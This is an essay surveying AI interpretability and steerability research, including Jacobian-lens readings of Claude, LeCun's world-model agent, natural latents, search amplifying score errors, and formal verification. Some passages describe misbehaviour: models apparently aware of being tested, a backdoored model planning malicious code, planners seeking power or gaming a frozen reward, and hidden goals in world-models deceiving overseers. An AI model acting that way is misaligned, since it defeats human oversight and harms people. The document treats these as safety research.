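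Stockfish, a free chess program that regularly wins computer championships, changed much as Sutton would expect. Until 2020 it searched through moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula that experts had written from chess concepts and tuned by testing. On 6 August 2020 its developers added a small neural network, trained on evaluations of millions of positions, that could do the scoring instead. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained about 93 points on the Elo rating scale over 60,000 games, and about 89 over another 40,000 games with more time and processors. A lead of 90 points corresponds to an expected score of about 63%. The program got stronger even though it now examined only half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

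Stockfish 12, the first official version with the network, was released on 2 September 2020 (*Stockfish NNUE*). According to Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, it was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. The developers kept the hand-written formula as an alternative until February 2024, when they removed it in Stockfish 16.1.

They kept the explicit search, which uses a method called alpha-beta. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least 1. If the opponent has a reply to another move that brings the score down to −2, the program can drop that move without checking other replies. This provably never changes the score that a full search to the same depth would give the position, whatever formula or network scores the positions where the search stops. Stockfish also uses riskier shortcuts that have no such guarantee. On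 the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 (2026) searches more than 500 million positions per second. People also still choose some of the network's inputs. In Stockfish 18 these include which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added information about pairs of pawns.

In both Cyc and Stockfish, hand-written knowledge lost. Neither case tested a readable system that learns its own knowledge, so they don't show that every readable design must lose. Chess also shows that a transparent procedure can remain useful when a learned component takes over the judgement. But the rules of chess determine exactly what each move does, whereas a program that plans its actions in an office or on a street has to learn what those actions will do.

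### Labels and what they stand for

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned whether the supposedly readable alternatives to deep learning are readable at all. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* begins with a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look clear, but the mathematics never uses them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both of these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the program runs exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

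Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean connecting its parts to things in the world. A node labelled "tree" may not reliably represent trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking what an unlabelled neuron represents. He suggests people may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody mistakes an unlabelled neuron for something they already understand. Earlier, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

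Byrnes agreed with the main point of Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* but thought the title was too strong. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, hardly anyone could interpret either. Byrnes expects that a probabilistic model with human-level general abilities would have billions of unlabelled nodes inferred from data, whereas such models today usually have a handful of readable parameters. A fair comparison has to allow for this because, as another comment on the post explains, people can't write all of a logical model's structure by hand, so logical models can solve the same problems as deep learning only if they generate their own structure.

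A variable's label is trustworthy when engineers control what the variable depends on. In the delivery robot's program, `stop_signal` means what its name suggests because a radio receiver sets it, and a technician can check the wiring. A concept that the robot has learned from its camera has no such wiring to check. Wentworth's argument therefore applies to the learned parts of a system, which make up nearly all of a capable one, while a few hand-built variables can keep their meaning. Wentworth has since worked on natural latents, which are concepts that different learners should arrive at independently, partly to find out when a learned concept can be matched to a human one.

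### Intuition and stated reasons

Even people can't inspect much of their own knowledge. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo's search is easy to follow as a series of board positions, but its neural network provides something more like a feeling about how promising a position is. This feeling draws on a huge number of games, and no short argument explains how.

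If people insisted on an explanation, AlphaGo's programmers could make it display a few lines of play that agree with the network's output. This might convince people without showing them why the network produced that output. Kulveit thinks that human experts often do the same. They reach a conclusion by intuition and then find an argument for it, so refuting the argument doesn't change their minds. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would play worse.

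Kulveit prefers to ask what experience an intuition is based on and how often it has been right. This is sensible advice about experts, and developers follow it when they test a model on thousands of tasks. But a good record is reassuring only about similar situations, and a steering theorem must also cover unfamiliar ones. A language model could also invent justifications when it explains its answers, so researchers want a way to examine its computation directly.

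### Unspoken words inside Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method for doing this with Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. A language model passes a long list of numbers, h, from layer to layer, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. The model computes its next word from the list at the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the list at layer ℓ affects the final list, and averaged this over positions in a thousand sample texts:

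J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying the list at layer ℓ by J(ℓ) estimates that list's contribution to the final list. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a score for every word or word fragment the model can produce. Words score high if the list tends to make the model produce them, now or later. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian matrix, so Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens. They call the part of the list that a few such words can account for the *J-space*.

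In one test, the text was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed the word "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unspoken middle step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in successively later layers.

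The lens might find words only because its designers built it to find them, so Gurnee and colleagues also located the hidden middle step by another method. They split the resulting pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space.

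Other results resemble Kulveit's distinction between reasons and intuition. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width. During this task, no numbers appear in the J-space, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties doesn't change the line breaks. If a user asks how many characters a line has, numbers do appear. In one example, the model answered 46, and the same replacement changed the answer to 65. So the model has the information in both cases, but it seems to pass through the J-space only when a question requires it.

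The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position across a range of layers. When they used the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and judging the sentiment of a text barely fell. The altered Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries and sonnets.

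Together these experiments are good evidence that a large model contains organised structure that people can read in words and use to change its answers, but they also show that much remains unread. The J-space usually holds about 25 word patterns at a time and never explains more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. The lens also represents only concepts with single-token names, although extensions can handle some longer ones. Interventions using the lens often fail. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, they got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

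Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their queries. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that the lens isn't limited to Claude, but others still need to repeat the larger experiments.

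The lens may already help with oversight. In a model whose trainers had made it prone to writing malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional" when Claude had apparently recognised that it was being tested. Finding such a word gives people a reason to investigate, but its absence is much weaker evidence, because a dangerous plan might depend on something the lens can't show.

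### The case against reading networks from the bottom up

In May 2025, more than a year before these results, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that the effort to reverse-engineer networks had failed. Their article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, treats AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly. They think people won't understand a model by tracing its neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule.

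They also argue that an explanation of an advanced model can't be both complete and short. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a description that short captured everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

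Their review of past methods gives several examples:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps were hardly showing what the network had learned.
- In 2021, researchers found sentences that strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and seemed to have something in common. With a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences.
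- In 2023, DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained less of the result.
- Sparse autoencoders try to separate the concepts that superposition mixes together. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave this work lower priority. On the task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline.

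Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes excitement after researchers found a combination of neurons that represented God in an artificially simple 512-neuron network, followed by confusion in 2024 and 2025. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that critics have questioned whether the field's methods are sound and whether they can ever handle large models. But Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thought that success stories were increasing fast.

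The argument about length is correct for a complete explanation, but people rarely need one. "The model identified the animal as a spider and then looked up its number of legs" is a very short explanation of one answer, and it correctly predicts what usually happens when someone replaces the spider concept inside the model with ant. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer. On Sonnet and Opus, such swaps failed to produce the expected answer in 30% of trials. In the test with sixteen kinds of question, most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, so researchers can partly predict them, but a rough prediction can still miss a dangerous exception.

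Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and report that they and others have used this approach to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. The J-lens also reads patterns across many neurons, so its success partly supports their advice. By late 2026 their verdict on returns looks too harsh. But their doubts about a full account of a large model still seem right, and a proof might need something closer to a full account.

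### Understanding a system in parts

Even if nobody can grasp a whole model at once, people might understand it one part at a time. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, described systems that can be understood this way. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its components interact strongly within each part and only weakly between parts.

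His example was the flow of heat in a building. Suppose a thick wall separates two rooms, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles. The cubicles in one room start at 30 and 10 degrees, and those in the other at 16 and 8. Each minute, the temperature difference between the two cubicles in each room halves, while the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks by 1%. After ten minutes, the cubicles in each room are within about 0.02 degrees of each other, but the averages still differ by about 7.2 degrees. For the first few minutes, one can therefore study each room almost as if the other didn't exist. Later, one can ignore the cubicles and describe each room by its average temperature alone.

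Large software projects are often modular because their designers limit how each part connects to the rest. Game engines, film renderers and epidemic simulators are too complex for any one person to understand in full, but teams can still find and repair faults in them. However, these programs model much less of the world than a language model does, so they don't show that all the knowledge in a language model could be modular.

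Simon expected evolved systems to be modular, because something built from stable parts keeps its finished parts when an accident interrupts its assembly. This reasoning doesn't directly apply to neural networks, because training can adjust every weight at each step and never has to assemble finished parts.

One can test for near-decomposability, in Simon's sense, by changing one part of a system and checking whether the others still work as before. Some of Gurnee and colleagues' results are encouraging. They showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Deliberate answers and routine text prediction thus seem to be partly separate. The J-space itself seems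 to be a small space that many processes share. Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence that the processing outside it consists of separate modules with specific functions, and nobody else has yet shown that it does.

Weak connections can also matter more than their size suggests. In another experiment, only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's pattern lay inside the J-space, but that share accounted for nearly all of the pattern's effect on whether Claude could report the concept.

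Many weak connections can also add up. Suppose a part of a network receives 1,000 outside influences, each 0.1% as strong as its own internal activity. Their combined strength is typically about 3% of that activity if they push in random directions, but 100% if they all push the same way. Tests on ordinary inputs may show only the 3%, but an attacker could search for inputs that align the influences, and training might align them by accident. A proof that treats the parts as separate has to rule out such alignment.

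*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an advanced agent's interaction with its environment will probably be computationally irreducible, so detailed data about its internals won't support reliable predictions. It suggests the more modest aim of finding coarser descriptions, which are more likely to allow prediction, as with the blocks of squares in Rule 146, but can answer fewer questions. To be useful for steering, a coarse description would at least have to include what the agent is trying to achieve. The lens can show a planned rhyme or a suspicious word, but nobody has shown that it can find a goal that governs everything a model does, or that current models have such a goal.

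## A readable goal with an unreadable world-model

Designers who accept that a capable system's knowledge will be hard to read could still try to keep its goal simple. AIXI already has this form, since its formula separates the vast sum over possible worlds from a plain total of rewards. A commenter who answered Byrnes's question about inscrutability thought most people would be content with such a split. In the commenter's view, people can't expect to read all of a superintelligent AI's world-model, because it will understand things they don't, but its values can be as simple as people like. The commenter hoped researchers might find the same split inside trained networks and replace the learned values with readable ones.

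A short program shows what the split would allow engineers to prove:

```
for each plan considered:
    future ← world_model(present, plan)
    cost ← task(future) + guardrail(future)
best ← the plan with the lowest cost
if guardrail(world_model(present, best)) > 1: stop
else: carry out best
```

Here `world_model` could be a network with a trillion weights. Whatever the network has learned, the program never starts a plan with a predicted guardrail cost above 1. But this guarantee covers only predicted costs. For it to constrain what actually happens, the cost functions have to identify the right things in the predicted future, even for the strange plans that a powerful search finds. The predictions also must not be deliberately misleading, as they might be if something inside the world-model has a goal of its own.

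### LeCun, Ruthenis and Mayer

The best-known design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He described it in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and is now developing it at AMI Labs, a Paris company that he launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, contrasts it with agents based on language models, which he thinks go straight from a situation to an action. His agent imagines sequences of actions and searches for one that minimises

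task cost(last predicted state) + Σ guardrail cost(each predicted state)

For a trip from a New York office to Paris, the upper level of the planner tries to reduce the distance to Paris. It gives the lower level the subgoal of getting to the airport, and the lower level works out how to find a taxi.

The agent learns its perception and world-model from data, but its costs are only partly learned. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a hard-wired *intrinsic cost*, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage or a broken rule, and a trainable *critic*, which predicts future values of that cost. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls such systems "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering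 and regulation keep low.

In *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025), agent-foundations researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes a world-model with no goal or planner attached. People would search it for knowledge that could make AI safe, such as a complete method for interpreting neural networks. He also wants people to be able to read the world-model, so he concedes less on readability than LeCun does. He compares the difficulty of reading it to that of understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

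Ruthenis's method is to have a program search for the shortest description of a large and varied body of data, written in a language people can read, such as Python. He expects the result to define complicated concepts in terms of simpler ones, because repeating information wastes space. Writing out a neural network would make the description long, since every weight adds to it. But a short Python program that trains a network also counts as a short description, even if the network is unreadable, as with AlphaZero. Ruthenis expects some trouble from programs that save space by being obscure, but he thinks practical adjustments could deal with it.

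He also argues that readable world-models must be possible because people can understand their own. But people know many things by intuition they can't explain, as Kulveit's Go players show, and Ruthenis grants that human world-models may not be fully symbolic.

The agenda needs a way to learn the concept that a set of variables has in common, and Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. It must also recognise a known concept in new variables, as when a newspaper's front page describes different events every day. He understands this problem conceptually but has not formalised it. Finally, the program must cut raw data into suitable samples, which seems to require the concepts it would learn from those samples. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* he says he has done little work on this. His profile page lists the agenda as his current work, but the latest post about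 it there is from September 2025.

Johannes Mayer, another AI safety researcher, wants people to understand how intelligence works and then use that understanding to build it. Ideally, the procedure that constructs the world-model would contain no unlabelled parameters, although the world-model itself would contain many. Designers could then limit how far ahead the AI searches, or work out which concepts a task requires and keep the AI from using any others, such as concepts about manipulating people.

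Byrnes replied that machine learning already works much like this, since only what the procedure learns is opaque. He added that nobody knows how much search a dangerous plan takes, and it might take less than the intended one. Keeping out psychology is also difficult, because an AI that can figure out how an engine works can figure out how people work. If its task is to design a better solar cell, manipulating people may be a good way to get money for more experiments.

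Mayer is right that a limit on search depth has a clearer meaning than a limit on a network's computing time, but it is useful for steering only if people know where to set it. Byrnes also doubts that proofs can cover an AI's effects in the real world, because no formal system contains the real world. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to supply a good enough formal model of it.

### Diamonds after a change of physics

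Suppose engineers want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers at MIRI liked this goal as a test case because it avoids all the difficulties of human values. The AI's world-model is a list of atoms, with the element and bonds of each. The goal takes one line:

count the carbon atoms that are bonded to four other carbon atoms

Later the AI learns nuclear physics and adopts a better model, which lists protons, neutrons and electrons. The new list has no entry for carbon, so the AI's count of carbon atoms is zero whatever it does, and it has no reason to prefer one plan to another. A programmer could define a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But some of these nuclei have eight neutrons instead of the usual six, and they slowly decay into nitrogen. The old model didn't distinguish them from other carbon, so the old goal doesn't determine whether they count. And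 if the AI then adopts a theory in which particles are disturbances in fields, the programmer has to write another definition. In 2011 Peter de Blanc named this kind of breakdown an *ontological crisis*.

Rewarding the AI for each diamond would avoid having to define a diamond, but the AI would then have the same reason as AIXI to seize the reward channel.

LeCun's design has the same problem. In the comments under Byrnes's critique of it, Byrnes asked how an immutable cost could keep reading a world-model whose internal variables change as it learns. Another commenter suggested making the upper levels of the world-model learn slowly enough for people and the other parts of the system to keep up, perhaps changing little over any five-year period. This might work for a household robot, but an AI scientist would be badly handicapped if it couldn't revise its basic concepts for five years.

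### Concepts that survive translation

John Wentworth and David Lorell have a more general answer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with hidden variables, or *latents*, but Bob's latents may be quite unlike Alice's. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

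- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Bob's latent has to meet only the first condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

For example, two playing cards might each have a colour and a number. The colours always match, and the numbers are unrelated to each other and to the colour. The colour is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and nothing else connects the cards. Bob might use a more complicated latent, such as the colour together with the first card's number, but we could still read the colour from it. He can't leave the colour out, because then his latent wouldn't explain why the colours match.

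For the "only if" half of the proof, Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ adds no information once it is known. He must then be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone. He could also use X₂, so he must be able to work out her latent from X₂ alone too, which means it meets the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for errors. If Bob's latent leaves ε₁ bits of connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained, and each of X₁ and X₂ leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ, then Bob's latent leaves at most

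ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits of uncertainty about Λ. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Either batch shows almost certainly whether heads or tails was more common in the other, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The bias fully explains the connection between the batches, so it determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

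Temperature is their main physical example. Any fair-sized portion of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and distant portions have little else in common. Diamond may well be similar, since each small piece of a stone has the same crystal structure, while the vibrations of atoms in distant pieces are nearly independent. If so, any good model of the stone must contain this structure in some form, and the AI could look for it again each time its model of physics changes.

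This is progress on the diamond problem, but the conditions are demanding. The old and new models must agree about X₁ and X₂, which could be how a diamond looks and what it scratches, but they may disagree about other things, such as radioactive decay. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. The theorem also proves that a translation exists without giving a way to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell say that finding it is hard work that remains to be done. Nobody has shown that manipulation, consent or what a person really wants is a natural latent, and a steerable AI would need at least some of these concepts.

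The error limit is also an average. If a translated concept is wrong in one situation out of 1,000, and nothing reveals which one, the error adds only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. But a planner that searches thousands of possible futures could end up in that situation every time.

### Search that finds the errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. Their true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner can't see these values, only a score that adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of 1,000 draws from such a curve averages about 3.24. Adding the error makes the scores √2 times as spread out as the values, so on average the winning plan has a score of

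3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6

True value and error contribute equally to the plan's apparent value, so its true value averages only about 2.3. The plan is much worse than it looks but still far better than a random one. With a million plans, the average true value rises to about 3.4, so extra search helps.

The result is very different if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose about 0.3% of errors exceed 100, as they do with a standard Cauchy distribution. About three of the 1,000 plans then have an error above 100, while hardly any true value is above 3. The plan with the largest error nearly always wins, and the winner's true value averages less than 0.01, about the same as a plan picked at random. Searching a million plans makes the result even worse.

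A weaker search can then do better. If the planner picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores, the true value averages about 0.33 with the Cauchy errors. With bell-curve errors, the same rule lowers the average from 2.3 to about 1.2, so it loses nearly half the value when the score was already reasonably good. Designers would need to know how bad the score's worst errors are, which is hard to learn from ordinary tests because those errors are rare.

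In these examples the errors are unrelated to the plans' true values. Real errors may be worse. For example, a plan can get a good score because it hides damage from the AI's cameras.

LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost in his design could include hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort at human pain. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that the first three would give the AI reasons to escape control, for example so that nobody could refuse to recharge it. He adds that removing them wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and a goal such as designing better solar cells also gives the AI reasons to seek power.

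LeCun's paper devotes only a few phrases to the kinder drives, so Byrnes has to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?" Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it inside the cost module. The frozen network might give an excellent score to a scene in which the robot has strapped people to beds and drugged them until they thank it, or to a film that the AI has edited to have just the right texture. The critic can make similar errors about plans unlike any the AI has tried. Byrnes stresses that the AI would seek out errors in both the network and the critic as it plans.

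Guardrails can fail in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot heavily penalizes any route that passes within a metre of a person, but fails to detect the people on one shortcut in 1,000. This will rarely matter if the robot compares only two shortcuts. But if it compares 10,000, about ten will have people on them that it can't see, and these will look like the best routes because they are short and seem empty.

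One commenter replied that the cost module would read the world-model's variables rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network more reliable, but people would then have to label variables they can't interpret. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests that the AI should reason from scientific theories, including theories of psychology and ethics, rather than from intuitive guesses. It presents this as a response to the problem, not a solution.

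Another option is to penalise plans that are unlike anything in the AI's experience. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but the obvious versions would also prevent the AI from inventing anything. Byrnes's argument requires only a planner that is good at reducing a number that fails to measure what people want, so it applies even if, as LeCun has argued, intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate.

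Experiments up to 2026 have mostly tested the other half of the design, planning with a learned world-model. LeCun presents several working examples. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of unlabelled video and a million images, and a version of it plans a robot's actions. A smaller system, DINO-WM, receives a picture of the state it should bring about and minimises

distance(representation of the predicted state, representation of the target picture)

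These systems make prediction easier by using a compressed representation that leaves out unpredictable details. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) compares this to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and ignores individual molecules. The goal also depends on this representation. The formula for distance is short, but a learned network determines what counts as close, and a guardrail can't protect anything the representation leaves out. LeCun's lecture includes guardrails in the design but presents no experiment testing whether they withstand a strong search. In December 2025, Byrnes was still calling for a field of "reward function design".

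### Goals inside the world-model

A world-model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves well has to do something like searching for good moves, and a model that predicts people has to represent their plans and goals. This is harmless if the model uses these goals only to predict what the people will do. Inner optimisation becomes dangerous when a search process inside the model has its own goal and influences the model's output to advance it.

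Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this could happen even with Solomonoff's prior, because it gives some weight to programs that simulate universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with Solomonoff's predictor. They could then reproduce that person's observations in some easily located part of their own universe. The program that simulates their universe and reads out that part would predict perfectly, until the beings changed the output at a moment when a false prediction would benefit them. Researchers who accept this argument call Solomonoff's prior *malign*.

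Whether the beings would succeed depends on program lengths that nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest program needs 1,000 bits for the laws of our universe and 300 to locate the camera whose pictures it predicts. The beings' program might need 1,000 bits for their laws, 100 to locate the output (they chose a place that is easy to describe), and 100 for their choice of whom to imitate. It would be 100 bits shorter than the honest program, so it would start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. If locating the camera took only 150 bits, the honest program would be 50 bits shorter and would start with more weight.

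Solomonoff's guarantee still limits the predictor's total error, and the beings' program loses weight whenever it makes a false prediction. But a single false prediction about whether a plan was safe could still cause harm. A better reply is that simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation. Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalize programs for the computation they use, but a real machine has limited computing power. The argument is therefore a warning to theorists who want to start from the ideal predictor and approximate it, but it provides little evidence about any network that engineers could train.

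Opinions differ on how much the danger matters for practical systems. Mayer hopes that people who fully understood the procedure for building world-models could ensure it never produced a dangerous mind. Ruthenis worries that his standalone world-model might contain simulated superintelligences or manipulate its readers into building one, and says he may have to cut the project back if he can't prevent this. Byrnes thinks the risk is low in designs like LeCun's and that engineers can reduce it further. He worries much more that every part will work as intended and the planner will find a catastrophic way to achieve a badly specified goal.

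His ranking seems right for a world-model trained only to predict accurately, because training then works against any hidden goal that makes predictions worse. Training does this less well in situations too rare for it to cover. The parts also may not stay as separate as the design suggests. In the comments on his critique, Byrnes argued that it helps to know where each part is stored and how it is updated. A commenter replied that the critic and the module that proposes actions will probably develop their own specialised world-models and planning abilities, and that values may leak into the main world-model unless engineers actively prevent it. Byrnes wasn't sure what the commenter meant and set the point aside as probably off-topic.

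The earlier proof about the planning program requires only that engineers keep the parts separate in the code, which they can do. If the world-model developed a goal, it could predict a harmless future for any plan that served that goal. The program would then carry out the plan, and the proof would still be valid.

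## Proofs about trained and deliberately restricted systems

Engineers already prove useful things about software without a theory of intelligence. They design each program so that they can check it, which avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem. A good example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the memory and hardware.

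### Twenty person-years for one kernel

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel always does what its specification requires. A program called a proof checker confirmed every step. The code has about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. The team spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof, including the tools and methods they had to develop, but only about two on designing and writing the kernel. At the same rate per line of code, proving a million-line program correct would take about 2,300 person-years.

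Nora Ammann directs a research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a helicopter. She adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, so verifying a million lines might take even longer than the simple estimate suggests.

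The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly. If a faulty chip changes a bit in memory, the theorem is still true but the kernel may fail. Klein and colleagues could prove that the kernel met a specification because designers can say exactly what a kernel should do. Engineers usually lack such a specification for a trained network, and nobody wrote its weights with a proof in mind.

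### Bounds for trained networks

A network is still a long piece of arithmetic, so a program can calculate limits on its outputs. Suppose a tiny network has an input x between 0.9 and 1.1 and an input y between 0 and 0.2, and computes

a = max(0, 2x − y), b = max(0, x − y), output = a − b

A simple verifier calculates that a is between 1.6 and 2.2 and b is between 0.7 and 1.1, so the output must be between 0.5 and 1.5. This holds for infinitely many inputs, but the range is wider than necessary. Both a and b are always positive here, so the output is just x and never falls below 0.9. The calculated range is too wide because the verifier treats a and b as if they varied independently. Halving the range of each input and checking the four combinations separately raises the lower limit to 0.7, but with 1,000 inputs there would be 2^1,000 combinations to check.

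Modern verifiers use cleverer bounds and can handle image networks with millions of weights. They mostly prove *local* properties, for example that no change of up to 1% in the brightness of the pixels will make a network misread a particular photo of a stop sign. The owner of a self-driving car wants a guarantee for every stop sign, but nobody can precisely define the set of all pictures that show one.

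In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a property of a network's behaviour on all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a task that is easy to specify, which was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has only about 8,300 weights. On average, the models get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right. Gross and colleagues also checked their method on 604 models that read lists of other lengths.

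The researchers learned from the weights how the models do this. A model gives larger numbers more *attention*, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into its output. If the input is 40, 38, 17 and 3, the 40 gets about twelve times as much attention as the 38. Even if the input is one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about 53% of the attention.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees. Each strategy is a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights, together with a proof that the true accuracy can't be lower. A few of them show the trade-off:

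| Strategy | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the attention pattern to check far fewer cases | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining parts of the model | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

The 95.3% strategy takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It relies on a theorem that if a model of this design is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it is also right on the original input. The strategies that took the least computation needed nearly everything the researchers had learned about the models, and their guarantees were weaker. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation matched the weights more closely.

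The guarantees get weaker because a strategy must assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. Suppose a network's score is the sum of contributions from two parts. For some inputs the parts contribute 5 and −4, and for all others −4 and 5, so the total is always 1. A strategy that examines each part alone must allow for both contributing −4, a total of −8. The trick in the table reduces this kind of error, and without it the guarantee roughly halves.

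Small remainders in the weights caused more serious trouble. Several of the model's matrices contain one strong pattern that the researchers understood, plus a remainder that looks like noise. When they simplified the matrices separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, although the real error was tiny. This could be much worse in a deep network, where small errors from many layers can add up, just as weak connections between a network's parts can. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the noise doesn't build up. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

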